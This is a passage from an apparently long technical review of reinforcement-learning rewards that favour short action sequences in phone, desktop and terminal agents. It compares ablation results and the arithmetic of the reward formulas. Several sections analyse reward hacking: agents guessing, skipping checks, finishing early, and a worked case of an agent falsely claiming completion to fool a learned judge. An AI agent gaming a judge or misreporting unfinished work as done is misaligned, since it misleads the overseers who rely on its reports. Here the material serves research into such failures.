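A reference length from outside the group, such as the length of a human route in OSWorld-Human, would reveal a habit that lengthens every attempt. But someone would have to work out a good route for each task, and Xu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 AndroidWorld tasks.

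### How much SPA changed the success rate

Xu and colleagues tested SPA in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised training. The full recipe has two other parts. Replay stores the attempts with the highest advantages and trains on them again, and failure filtering reduces how often the agent practises tasks on which all its attempts keep failing. The scores are success rates on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, averaged over three runs:

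| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full MobileRL | 71.1% |
| Without SPA | 69.1% |
| Without failure filtering | 64.8% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without replay and SPA | 58.5% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8% |

Adding SPA to a version that already has replay raises the success rate by 2.0 percentage points, or between two and three tasks. This is the smallest contribution of the three parts, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and it could easily be chance. Treating the three runs as 348 independent attempts gives the difference a standard error of about 3.5 points. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because both versions face the same tasks, but it also leaves out the variation from retraining each version. In their main results, Xu and colleagues report 72.0 per cent for the full 7B agent, 0.9 points more than in the ablation.

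Without replay, SPA appears to contribute more, 5.1 points. But the version with neither replay nor SPA collapsed after about 30 of the 100 training updates, so its score of 58.5 per cent, barely above the starting point, may reflect that collapse more than the usual value of SPA. Xu and colleagues conclude that replay and SPA are both necessary for stable training, but their results show a collapse only when both were missing. The versions that lacked just one of them ended well above the starting point.

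Removing SPA also changes which attempts the agent replays. Replay selects attempts by their advantage, and with SPA the short successes in a group have the highest advantages. The agent therefore replays them more often, which favors short routes beyond the effect of the reward itself. Without SPA, all successes in a group have the same advantage. The difference of 2.0 points thus combines the effects of the changed reward and the changed replay buffer.

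SPA's benefit became noticeable in training only after about 60 updates. Xu and colleagues suggest that trajectories without SPA had become too long by then. Another explanation, based on the advantage formula, is that more groups consist entirely of successes late in training, and only SPA provides a signal in those groups. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compares $\alpha = 1.0$ only with no SPA, so it doesn't show whether a weaker setting would work better.

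The paper is inconsistent about how the agents in the ablation were scored during training. In one passage, Xu and colleagues say they used only AndroidWorld to avoid bias from the judge that scores tasks from AndroidLab, a second Android benchmark. In the limitations section, they say that all the ablations involved this judge. Both could be true if the agents trained on tasks from both benchmarks and the reported scores come from AndroidWorld alone. In that case, judging errors may have affected the training of every agent in the ablation.

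The larger 9B agent scored 75.8 per cent on AndroidWorld according to one version of the paper, and 80.2 per cent according to the abstract that Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Neither score helps measure SPA's effect, because the ablation covers only the 7B agent.

### Shorter attempts on failed tasks

The evidence that SPA shortens trajectories is stronger than the evidence that it raises success. Xu and colleagues compared the agents trained with and without SPA on each task and counted a win for the one that used fewer steps. The agent trained with SPA won more often at all four levels of difficulty (up to 10 steps, 11 to 20, 21 to 30, and more than 30). But a win rate doesn't show how many steps the agent saved, because finishing one step sooner counts as much as finishing 20 steps sooner.

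They also grouped the tasks by outcome. On tasks that both agents completed, the agent trained with SPA took fewer steps more often than the other agent did. This is the best evidence that it took more efficient routes, although some of the steps it left out may have been useful checks. It also took fewer steps more often on tasks that only one agent completed and, by the largest margin, on tasks that both failed.

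This last result most likely occurred because the agent carried over what it had learned from successful attempts. One model handles every task, and it cannot predict which attempts will fail. SPA doesn't reward short failures, and the averaging in MobileRL's formula penalizes each action more heavily in a short failure than in a long one, so neither directly explains the result.

Xu and colleagues conclude that SPA shortens attempts whether or not they succeed, but they do not separate two possible reasons why failed attempts got shorter. The agent may have learned to stop repeating useless actions, so it wasted less time before failing. Or it may have learned to issue Finish sooner, so it gave up on tasks that needed more work or wrongly declared them complete.

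Giving up sooner may have done little harm on these tasks, since the agent trained without SPA took more steps and also failed. The harm would appear on tasks that only the agent without SPA completed, but the comparison groups those with tasks that only the agent with SPA completed. The overall success rate did not fall, so any such losses were no larger than the gains elsewhere, but the average could hide a number of tasks on which the agent stopped too soon.

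The recorded trajectories could answer much of this question. If agents trained without SPA usually failed by reaching the step limit, and those trained with it tried the same options with fewer repetitions before failing, then SPA reduced waste. If agents trained with SPA more often issued Finish before opening a necessary screen or saving a form, then it taught them to stop early.

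## Other formulas that reward short action sequences

SPA compares the length of each successful attempt with that of the shortest successful attempt in its group. Other formulas use a different reference length or none. They also differ in how quickly the reward falls as an attempt gets longer and in the reward a failed attempt gets.

### Discounting a success by its length

Discounts for slow successes go back to research on small web tasks. The 2017 platform World of Bits came with MiniWoB, a benchmark that *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) describes as tasks on self-made toy websites with predefined rewards. In its successor, MiniWoB++, an agent clicks buttons or completes forms on a simulated page. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) used these tasks with a success-gated discount and a reward between −1 and 1. As in earlier work, only a completed task earns a positive reward, and taking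 more steps reduces it.

MiniWoB++ also provided an early example of agents stopping too soon. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) reports that agents trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning tended to press Submit before ticking all the required boxes. The paper attributes this to overfitting to parts of the demonstrations.

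Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, apply a similar discount to phone agents. An attempt that a judge accepts as successful earns

$$R=\text{clip}\left(e^{-\lambda T},\,a_{\min},\,a_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly the reward falls with the number of steps $T$, and the clip keeps the result between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. Failures receive a penalty instead, which is largest for short failures. The paper doesn't give values for $\lambda$, $a_{\min}$, $a_{\max}$ or the size of the penalty.

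With $\lambda = 0.05$, each extra step lowers the reward by about 5 per cent, whether the task needs 5 steps or 20, but under SPA an extra step matters much more on a short task. The lower limit can remove the incentive to use fewer steps. With the same $\lambda$ and $a_{\min} = 0.5$, a success in 14 steps and one in 25 steps both earn 0.5.

This formula has no reference length, so a perfect attempt earns 0.37 on a 20-step task and 0.78 on a 5-step task. GRPO reduces the effect of this difference because it compares only attempts at the same task. If failures earned zero and the clip had no effect, all rewards in a group would share the factor $e^{-\lambda T_{\min}}$, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. MobileGUI-RL penalizes failures, so the factor doesn't cancel completely.

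Shi and colleagues tested the reward by replacing it with a plain 0-or-1 outcome reward. These are the success rates on AndroidWorld:

| Version | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Trained with a 0-or-1 reward | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| Trained with the full reward | 30.0% | 44.8% |

The full reward accounts for most of the improvement from training, but it differs from the 0-or-1 reward in several ways. It favours short successes, penalizes failures according to their length, and provides a training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. The comparison can't separate these effects. It also covers only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the agents took fewer steps.

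The extra signal may explain much of the gain. MobileGUI-RL starts with easy tasks, on which all the attempts in a group often succeed. It samples eight attempts per task for the 7B model and four for the 32B model. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, every attempt will succeed in about 17 per cent of groups of eight and 41 per cent of groups of four. A 0-or-1 reward would therefore leave more of the 32B model's groups without a training signal, which fits the larger drop in its score. But the two models differ in other ways, and the scores are noisy. If each score comes from a single pass through the 116 tasks, each drop has a standard error of about 6 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models show a drop.

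Two further training runs would help. One would keep the penalty for failures but give every success a reward of 1. The other would separate the preference for speed from the extra training signal by keeping the discount but skipping groups in which every attempt succeeds.

A calendar example in the paper suggests that the discount doesn't prevent an agent from learning necessary steps. Before reinforcement learning, the agent didn't add the event's description or set its end time. After training, it did both. This is only one example, and Shi and colleagues don't report how often the agent left something out before or after training.

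### Using the group's average length

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, train a desktop agent that can either click through an interface or call a tool, such as a function that creates a spreadsheet table directly. They add a length reward to the outcome reward. For a successful attempt, it is

$$L=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{\bar T-T}{\bar T} & \text{if } T<\bar T\\[8pt] \exp\left(-\dfrac{T-\bar T}{T_{\max}-\bar T}\right) & \text{if } T\ge\bar T\end{cases}$$

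Here $\bar T$ is the average number of steps in the group and $T_{\max}$ is the step limit, set to 30. A failed attempt gets no length reward.

A success of average length gets $L = 1$. Shorter successes can approach 2, and a success on the last permitted step gets 0.37. The length reward has a weight of 0.2, so it adds between 0.07 and 0.40 to the outcome reward of 1. Even the slowest success therefore gets a much higher reward than a failure, which SPA at full strength does not guarantee.

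The incentive to save a step depends on whether an attempt is shorter or longer than the group average. If the average is 10 steps, each step saved below it adds 0.10 to $L$, while the first step above it subtracts only about 0.05. Attempts that are already short therefore gain the most from dropping another step, which might be a check. This reverses when the average exceeds half the step limit.

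ToolCUA trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures, so the length reward never provides the entire training signal, and its weight can't cancel out as SPA's $\alpha$ does when every attempt succeeds. For example, a group of 32 attempts might have 16 successes in 5 steps, 15 successes in 10 steps, and one failure in 10 steps. Without the reward for tool use, the short successes get an advantage of +0.37 and the long ones −0.03. If the failure had been a 10-step success and the group had stayed in training, the advantages would have been +1 and −1.

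The agent also gets the tool-use reward, which has a weight of 0.4, only if it completes the task. It must call at least one tool on a task labelled as suitable for tools, and none on other tasks. This could encourage padding because, in a group averaging 10 steps, adding a useless tool call to a successful attempt lowers its length reward by at most 0.02 but can add 0.4 for tool use. This follows from the formula, but Hu and colleagues don't report that their agent did it.

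Their ablation removes the length and tool rewards together. Without them, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower after 20 training updates, and trajectories did not get steadily shorter but grew again after temporary decreases. The combination seems to help, but the ablation doesn't show how much the length reward contributes.

The step counts suggest that tools matter more than shorter clicking routes:

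| Setting | Base model: success | Base model: steps | ToolCUA: success | ToolCUA: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actions only | 29.0% | 19.2 | 42.9% | 19.4 |
| Tools available | 28.2% | 19.3 | 46.8% | 14.9 |

Without tools, the trained agent completes many more tasks than the base model but takes as many steps. It saves steps only when tools are available, partly because a tool call can replace a series of clicks. With tools available, its average also fell from 16.8 steps to 14.5 on tasks labelled as not needing them, so replacing clicks doesn't explain the whole saving.

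### Setting a budget in advance

The references in SPA and ToolCUA shift as the agent improves. Han and Qian (2026), in *WM-R1*, instead use the length of a known solution. They train phone agents in a simulation, in which a second model, called a world model, predicts the screen that follows each action. Their budget is

$$B=p\,T_{\text{ref}}+(1-p)\,T_{\max}$$

where $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the reference solution, $T_{\max}$ is the limit of 15 steps, and $p$ is the share of sub-tasks the agent completed. The length reward depends on how far the attempt is above or below the budget, $\delta=(T-B)/B$:

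$$L=\begin{cases}\max(0.5-0.5\,\delta,\;0.1)&\text{for a success}\\ \min(0.9\,\delta-0.1,\;-0.1)&\text{for a failure}\end{cases}$$

The total reward adds $0.5L$ to the outcome reward. A successful attempt has completed every sub-task, so its budget is the reference length. If that is 5 steps, a success in 5 steps gets $L = 0.5$. At 9 steps $L$ reaches its minimum of 0.1, and further steps don't lower it. Finishing in fewer steps than the reference raises $L$, but the judge limits such shortcuts by requiring actions equivalent to the reference solution.

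Failed attempts are instead penalized less the longer they run. An attempt that stops after 2 steps with no sub-task completed gets $L = -0.88$, while one that fails after 15 steps gets $-0.1$. This discourages giving up early, but an agent that is going to fail anyway can reduce its penalty by continuing to act.

Like SPA, a fixed reference doesn't discourage redundant actions that occur in every successful attempt. If every attempt takes 7 steps where 5 would do, the fixed reference lowers all their rewards equally, and GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages are still zero. Some attempt must find the shorter route before GRPO can favor it.

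Removing the length reward lowered WM-R1's success rate on AndroidWorld from 39.8 to 36.5 per cent. On tasks whose reference solution has at least five steps, the rate fell from 32.7 to 30.1 per cent. Han and Qian explain that redundant steps let more errors accumulate. The step limit could also contribute, because they allow only 15 steps per task in this test, and an agent that wastes a few may run out before it finishes. Testing with a higher limit would show whether the shorter routes are also more reliable. The ablation also removes both halves of the formula, so the benefit might come partly from the penalty for short failures.

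WM-R1 has a second efficiency reward, with a weight of 0.1, for using the world model sparingly. Before it acts, the agent can ask the world model to preview the result of an action. A successful attempt earns more if it uses fewer previews than the group's average. During training, the number of previews per attempt fell from about 4.2 to 1.8. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning to save previews for critical decisions. But the reward favours fewer previews in any successful attempt, so the count would also fall if the agent were dropping useful checks. It is somewhat reassuring that the success rate was 2.6 points lower in the ablation without this reward.

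### Favouring short successes inside the loss

It is also possible to leave the outcome reward alone and change how strongly the model learns from each success. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, do this with a method called LACL-GUI. It builds on REAL, an existing loss that treats training as a classification problem, in which the model should make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. With the settings Gu and colleagues use, the part of the loss for successes is

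$$\mathcal{L}^{+}=\log\left(1+\sum_j e^{-s_j}\right)$$

The sum runs over the successful attempts, and $s_j$ measures how much more likely the updated model is to take the actions in attempt $j$ than the old model was. More exactly, it is the average over the attempt's steps of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. LACL-GUI replaces $s_j$ with

$$\tilde s_j=s_j+0.03\,(T_j-\mu)$$

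where $\mu$ is a weighted average length of the group's successes. The weight of each success in the update is proportional to $e^{-\tilde s_j}$, so shorter successes count more. At the start of an update, when the new and old models are the same, a 5-step success gets $e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$ times the weight of a 10-step one.

The long successful run still has a positive weight, so training makes its actions more likely, whereas SPA can give a slow successful run a negative advantage.

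REAL already favours short successes, because $s_j$ averages over steps, as MobileRL's published formula does. The new term strengthens this preference modestly, raising the influence of an action in the 5-step attempt from 2 to about 2.3 times that of an action in the 10-step attempt.

Gu and colleagues prove that their loss differs from REAL's only by terms of order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the coefficient 0.03, and conclude that the method preserves the basic distinction between success and failure. But the theorem applies to the value of the loss, whereas training follows its gradient, which changes at order $\varepsilon$. The 16 per cent difference in the example above is such a change. Without changes of this order, the length term would have almost no effect.

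They trained and tested on the same 222 OSWorld tasks and reported the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. The 8B agent completed 50.0 per cent of the tasks with LACL-GUI, 47.3 per cent with REAL, and 47.2 per cent with GRPO. For the 4B agent, the figures were 44.5, 43.0 and 42.2 per cent. LACL-GUI's lead over REAL with the 8B agent is about six tasks, which could easily be chance. LACL-GUI also changes how the model learns from failures, and they report no ablation that isolates the preference for short successes.

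The lengths are more informative. Gu and colleagues compared the 8B agents on tasks where the base model, REAL and LACL-GUI all had the same outcome:

| Tasks | Base model | REAL | LACL-GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks that all three completed | 19.8 steps | 9.1 steps | 8.2 steps |
| 93 tasks that all three failed | 36.1 steps | 29.9 steps | 26.7 steps |

On the completed tasks, REAL, which has no explicit efficiency reward, had already achieved more than 90 per cent of the reduction. This is evidence against the idea that training on outcomes alone generally makes successful trajectories longer. It doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' account of MobileRL, since REAL uses a different loss and its averaging favours short successes. The further reduction from LACL-GUI was uneven, with successful spreadsheet attempts shortening from 16.0 to 10.2 steps while those in the video player VLC lengthened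 from 5.0 to 10.8.

When an attempt fails, LACL-GUI compares screenshots to estimate where it left the route of the shortest known success, then counts the steps after that point. Training suppresses the attempt more strongly the more of these steps it contains. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two failed attempts to switch the image editor GIMP from a dark to a light theme. One agent opened the theme settings and stopped after four steps without selecting the light theme. The other left the successful route at the same point but made two more useless clicks before stopping.

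LACL-GUI's length term gives the six-step failure about 6 per cent more weight than the four-step failure, in which the agent simply stopped. Because LACL-GUI also averages over steps, it still suppresses each action in the four-step failure, including the premature stop, about 40 per cent more than each action in the six-step failure.

### Can a failed attempt earn the speed bonus?

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement*, use a length reward without an explicit condition for success. Their agent, CogniGUI, lists the elements on a screen and chooses among them. If a choice fails, it marks that element as tried and considers the others. The "iteration round reward" is

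$$R_{\text{iter}}=\frac{S_{\max}-S+1}{S_{\max}}$$

where $S$ is the number of steps in the current path and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number among all valid solution paths. Shorter paths earn more. The definition of $S_{\max}$ suggests that Wei and colleagues had successful paths in mind, and if every attempt continues until it finds the right element, a gate is unnecessary. But if an attempt can end in failure and still receive this reward, a quick failure earns more than a slow success.

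Unlike the iteration-round reward, their evaluation score has a gate. The score is the number of steps a human expert needs divided by the number the agent took, but it is zero if the agent exceeds 20 tries on any screen. The ablations vary how the agent filters elements and reasons, not the iteration-round reward, so they don't show whether the missing gate affected training.

As a worked example, the table below applies the formulas to a single group with a 5-step success, a 10-step success and a 2-step failure. The MobileGUI-RL values use $\lambda = 0.05$, no clipping, a maximum failure penalty of 0.5 and a limit of 25 steps. The WM-R1 values use a 5-step reference solution and a failed attempt that completed no sub-task. The last row adds an ungated iteration-round reward to an ordinary outcome reward, with $S_{\max} = 10$. The table leaves out rewards for format, tool use and previews.

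| Method | Reference length | Reward for a success | 5-step success | 10-step success | 2-step failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, α = 1 | Shortest success in the group | $T_{\min}/T$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MobileGUI-RL | None | $e^{-0.05T}$ | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.46 |
| ToolCUA | Average of the group | $1+0.2L$ | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0 |
| WM-R1 | Reference solution | $1+0.5L$ | 1.25 | 1.05 | −0.44 |
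| LACL-GUI | Weighted average of successes, used in the loss | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Outcome reward plus ungated bonus | Longest valid path | $1+R_{\text{iter}}$ | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Only the ungated bonus makes failing quickly worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either attempt a 10-step route, which succeeds with probability $p$, or give up after 2 steps. If a failed attempt also takes 10 steps, attempting the route earns $p + 0.1$ on average. Giving up earns 0.9, so the agent does better by giving up unless its chance of success is above 80 per cent.

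Giving the bonus a smaller weight $w$ lowers this threshold to $0.8w$, so with a weight of 0.1 the agent should try whenever its chance of success exceeds 8 per cent. But GRPO can cancel the effect of the smaller weight on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four after 2 steps and four after 10. The attempts then differ in reward only through the bonus, so the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1 however small $w$ is, just as $\alpha$ cancels out in SPA when every attempt succeeds. The agent then learns to fail faster on the tasks where it most needs to explore. MobileGUI-RL, ToolCUA and LACL-GUI prevent this effect by skipping groups in which every attempt fails.

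A multiplicative reward avoids the problem because a failure's outcome reward is zero, so the product is zero whatever the speed factor. An additive bonus also works if only successes receive it, as in ToolCUA. This version also penalizes slow successes less. In the example group, the 10-step success gets an advantage of +0.66 under ToolCUA and 0 under SPA. With the ungated bonus, which failures also receive, its advantage is −0.34 because the quick failure raises the group's mean.

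Success gating depends on correctly judging which attempts succeeded. If a judge wrongly accepted the 2-step failure, SPA would give it the full reward of 1 and lower the reward of the genuine 5-step success to 0.4.

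## Stopping too early: guesses, skipped checks and fooled judges

With success gating, a quick failure earns no speed bonus. An agent can still earn more reward overall by hurrying if the bonus from its quick successes exceeds the reward it loses by failing more often. Gating also relies on a rule or a judge to recognise success, so an agent may learn to satisfy the rule or judge quickly without doing the task.

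### When hurrying earns more

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. The careful way takes 10 steps, including looking up a detail and checking the result, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The hasty way takes 5 steps, relies on a guess, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A plain outcome reward favours the careful way, which earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.7 for the hasty way.

If the shortest success in the group is a hasty one, SPA gives a careful success $1-\alpha(10-5)/10=1-0.5\alpha$. The average rewards are then

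$$\text{careful: } 0.9\,(1-0.5\alpha)=0.9-0.45\alpha,\qquad \text{hasty: } 0.7$$

Hurrying earns more once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. At MobileRL's setting of $\alpha = 1$, it earns 0.70 and care earns 0.45.

More generally, let $p_c$ and $T_c$ be the success rate and length of the careful way, and $p_h$ and $T_h$ those of the hasty way. Hurrying earns more when

$$\alpha>\frac{1-p_h/p_c}{1-T_h/T_c}$$

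The numerator is the share of its successes that the agent gives up, and the denominator is the share of its steps that it saves. In the example, these are 22 per cent and 50 per cent. With $\alpha = 1$, the approach with more successes per step gets the higher reward. A guess that halves the number of steps therefore gets a higher reward if it succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time.

The same formula shows when a check raises the average reward. In the calendar task, opening the saved event turns a 5-step route into a 6-step one. With $\alpha = 1$, the extra step raises the average reward only if it increases the success rate by more than a fifth in relative terms. If an agent already gets the event right 84 per cent of the time, even a check that caught every mistake would lower its average reward. On a 20-step task, the same is true above a success rate of about 95 per cent. These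 figures overstate the benefit of checking, because correcting a mistake takes further steps.

These calculations assume that careful attempts all take one fixed number of steps and hasty attempts another, that the success verdicts are correct, and that every group contains a hasty success. The last assumption may not hold for an agent that rarely hurries. If all 16 attempts in a MobileRL group are careful, $T_{\min}$ is 10 and every success earns the full reward. If exactly one attempt is hasty, it sets $T_{\min}$ only when it succeeds, which happens in 70 per cent of groups. The careful attempts then average a reward of $0.9-0.315\alpha$, and the threshold for $\alpha$ rises from 0.44 to 0.63. At $\alpha = 1$, hurrying still earns more, 0.70 against 0.585.

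Dividing by the standard deviation works in the opposite direction. Take the same group, with one hasty attempt and 15 careful ones, all independent. Under a plain outcome reward, the hasty attempt's advantage averages −0.57, so training discourages it. With SPA, the average rises to about zero at $\alpha = 0.01$ and to +1.23 at $\alpha = 1$. The rise at $\alpha = 0.01$ comes from the 14 per cent of groups in which all 16 attempts succeed. In those groups $\alpha$ cancels out and the hasty attempt gets +3.87, which offsets nearly all of the penalty for its more frequent failures. A small $\alpha$ may therefore protect accuracy much less than one would expect from the reward formula.

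### An experiment with terminal agents

The clearest controlled test of such a trade used agents that type commands into a terminal, not GUI agents. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a computer-security task in which a program verifies success. They count effort in rounds. A round is one call to the model and all the commands the model issues in that call, so it corresponds to a step.

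They trained one supervised checkpoint four times, each time with a different reward and for 1,000 updates. Every reward gives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, with a small penalty for malformed commands. The round bonus adds $1-H/20$ to a success, where $H$ is the number of rounds it took. The latency bonus adds $0.1\,(1-C/540)$, where $C$ is the time in seconds that the model calls and commands took, with a cap on each call. Neither bonus can fall below zero, and failures get no bonus, so every success earns more than every failure.

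Every 100 updates, they ran the agent 100 times on new instances of the task. The table compares each agent's selected checkpoint, chosen mainly for success within 20 rounds, with its last one:

| Reward | Selected checkpoint: success within 5 rounds | Selected checkpoint: success within 20 rounds | Last checkpoint: success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
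| Outcome and latency bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The selected checkpoints have success rates within 3 points of one another at 20 rounds. With the round bonus alone, the agent solved 80 per cent of the tasks within five rounds, compared with 50 per cent with the outcome reward. But by the end of training, the round bonus had lowered success by 8 points, both on its own (from 83 to 75 per cent) and when added to the latency bonus (from 87 to 79 per cent).

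Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus rewarded the shortcut of trying familiar solutions before gathering any evidence that they fitted the case. Both agents trained with the bonus often did this in their first round. The researchers offer this only as a plausible reason and didn't test it, for example by preventing the agent from guessing in the first round. Success on new instances fell with all four rewards while success in training stayed high, so the agents were overfitting to the training tasks even without a bonus.

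The difference is also uncertain. With 100 runs per checkpoint, each 8-point gap has a standard error of nearly 6. Pooling the two comparisons reduces the standard error to about 4, so the effect is about two standard errors from zero. These standard errors include only the random variation between test runs. The comparison appears to use one training run per reward, and retraining could give a different result.

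The experiment also does not show that rewarding speed is safer than rewarding fewer rounds. The round bonus could add up to 0.95 to the reward and the latency bonus at most 0.1, and Normann and colleagues did not vary these weights. In their calibration runs, 99 per cent of successes took less than 272 seconds, so the latency bonus rarely differed by more than 0.05 between two successes. The latency bonus may have done less harm simply because it was weaker. One reason to expect a real difference is that several guesses tried in parallel count as only one round, whereas each command reduces the latency bonus.

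The round bonus is milder than SPA at full strength. If the careful and hasty policies from the earlier example took 10 and 5 rounds, they would earn 1.25 and 0.93 on average, so the formula alone would reward the careful policy more. The agent may still have learned to guess because guessing barely reduced its accuracy in training, where familiar solutions usually worked. In that case the drop in accuracy appears only on unfamiliar tasks, so a designer would see it by evaluating on new tasks but not by watching the training reward. Normann and colleagues avoided most of the drop by choosing early checkpoints.

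The experiment doesn't let an agent stop too early. A run ends only when the program verifies success or the agent reaches the round limit, and if the agent stops issuing commands, the software prompts it to continue. A wrong guess therefore uses up one round. But when a GUI agent guesses a date, saves the event and issues Finish, the attempt ends and the wrong event stays in the calendar. The experiment is evidence about guessing before looking, but it doesn't directly test premature Finish actions.

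MobileRL's main test would probably not expose this kind of guessing. Xu and colleagues created the AndroidWorld training tasks by changing the content and starting conditions of the benchmark's own tasks, then removing exact matches with the test set. An agent that had learned to skip a lookup on a familiar type of task could still do well. They also tested on AndroidControl, a set of recorded human demonstrations that they left out of reinforcement learning. When the agents received only the overall goal, reinforcement learning lowered the success rate from 77.5 to 73.9 per cent for the 9B agent and from 72.8 to 71.3 per cent for the 7B agent. These drops don't necessarily indicate shortcuts, because an action counts as correct only if it matches the demonstrator's, so an agent that found a better route would lose points too. There is also no version without SPA to compare with.

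### Efficiency rewards for tool use

Two studies of agents that call software tools suggest that the form of the efficiency reward matters. *ASTRA* (2026) combines recall, which rewards the agent for solving more of the sub-tasks, with precision, which penalizes incorrect or irrelevant tool calls. When it tested precision alone, the number of turns per attempt dropped sharply because the reward discouraged tool calls in general. With the combined reward, the length of attempts stayed stable. Precision alone is more extreme than SPA, since it doesn't reward finishing the task, but the result shows how quickly an agent can respond to a reward for doing less.

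*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) found a benefit from an efficiency penalty. It applies only above a budget $B$, which depends on the number of calls in a reference solution plus some slack:

$$R_{\text{eff}}=-\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\;n-B)}{B}$$

where $n$ is the number of tool calls. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. Part of the reason may be that another component of the reward gives credit for matching the reference calls, which encourages an agent to make extra calls in the hope of a match. The penalty had an excess to correct, and a GUI agent with a plain outcome reward may not have the same one.

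The slack also removes the incentive to drop useful steps. If the calendar task had a budget of 7 steps, a 5-step route and a 6-step route with a check would earn the same reward if both succeeded, and the check would increase the reward whenever it prevented an error. But such a budget, like any reference length from outside the group, requires a known solution for each task.

### Early finishing in GUI training

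Reports from GUI training describe agents that finish too early, but they don't attribute this to a length reward. Shi and colleagues penalize early exits in MobileGUI-RL because, they write, agents trained with sparse rewards, which come only at the end of an attempt, often learn to give up when a task is difficult or ambiguous. They attribute this to the lack of feedback during the attempt, so the same behaviour could appear without any speed bonus. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a penalty of 0.1 for a software agent that exits before making a minimum number of tool calls.

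Gu and colleagues show a single case of an agent stopping too early, in GIMP, and don't compare how often agents trained with and without the length term do this. The shorter failed attempts in MobileRL come from a proper comparison, but they don't establish whether rewarding short sequences makes agents stop too early more often, either.

No published GUI experiment appears to isolate a length reward as the cause of early finishing or skipped checks. The design that Normann and colleagues used could easily be applied to GUI agents. A researcher could train two agents from the same checkpoint, one with the length reward and one without, then inspect the device whenever an agent issues Finish and count how often the task is incomplete. To measure skipped checks, the researcher could plant an error that a check would reveal, such as a form that opens with the wrong date, and count how often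 each agent notices it. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that SPA leads GUI agents to rush rests on the arithmetic and on evidence from other kinds of agent.

### What one false success does under SPA

So far the success verdicts have been correct. The damage from a false success that sets $T_{\min}$ can be worked out for a whole group. Suppose the agent opens the calendar and immediately issues Finish. MobileRL's Finish action can carry a message, which the judge also receives, so the agent might claim that it has added the event, and the judge might believe it. The group contains seven other attempts: three real successes of 10, 10 and 12 steps, and four failures. With $T_{\min}=2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the false success earns 1, the 10-step successes earn 1 − 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.60, and the 12-step success earns 0.58. The mean reward is 0.348 and the standard deviation 0.369. The table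 gives the resulting advantages, along with those for a plain outcome reward and for MobileRL's setting of $\alpha = 1$:

| Reward and verdict | 2-step false success | 10-step successes | 12-step success | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, judge fooled | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| SPA, α = 0.5, judge fooled | +1.77 | +0.68 | +0.64 | −0.94 |
| SPA, α = 1, judge fooled | +2.54 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
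| SPA, α = 1, judge correct | −0.77 | +1.40 | +1.04 | −0.77 |

Without SPA, the judge's mistake adds one bad example to three good ones, all with equal weight. With $\alpha = 1$, training most strongly reinforces finishing after two steps. The agent learns almost nothing from the real successes, and the actions of the 12-step success become slightly less likely.

The averaging in MobileRL's published formula makes this worse, because it gives more weight to each step of a short attempt. Even with a plain outcome reward, the false Finish has 5 times the influence of any single action in a 10-step success, and about 13 times with SPA at $\alpha = 0.5$.

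SPA also lowers the number of mistakes a judge has to make before cheating pays. Suppose honest work takes 10 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Under a plain outcome reward, finishing after 2 steps earns more only if the judge accepts over 90 per cent of such attempts. If SPA applies and every group contains at least one false success of this kind, the figure is 54 per cent for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 18 per cent for $\alpha = 1$. (When false successes are still rare, many groups have no such attempt and the figures are higher.)

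A judge does less damage when it rejects a real success than when it accepts a false one. The rejected attempt gets 0, and if it was the shortest success, $T_{\min}$ rises and the other successes get slightly higher rewards. A designer who combines SPA with a judge should therefore worry more about false successes, particularly in very short attempts.

MobileRL was exposed to this risk in part of its training, where Xu and colleagues used a judge to score attempts at 1,103 AndroidLab tasks. To train the judge, they had three strong commercial models score recorded attempts and used the majority vote as the label for tasks without a rule. On 1,000 attempts with verified labels, the best version of the judge was right 86 per cent of the time. They don't report how many of its errors were failures marked as successes. Suppose it misjudges 14 per cent of both successes and failures, and the agent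 succeeds 39 per cent of the time, as the 7B agent did on AndroidLab's test tasks before reinforcement learning. About one in five of the attempts it accepted would then be failures.

Xu and colleagues found that the training curve was less smooth on AndroidLab than on AndroidWorld, which they attribute to the judge. But they don't report how long the wrongly accepted attempts were. If most were long attempts with a small error near the end, they would rarely have set $T_{\min}$, and the distortion in the table would have been uncommon.

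### Replaying the mistake

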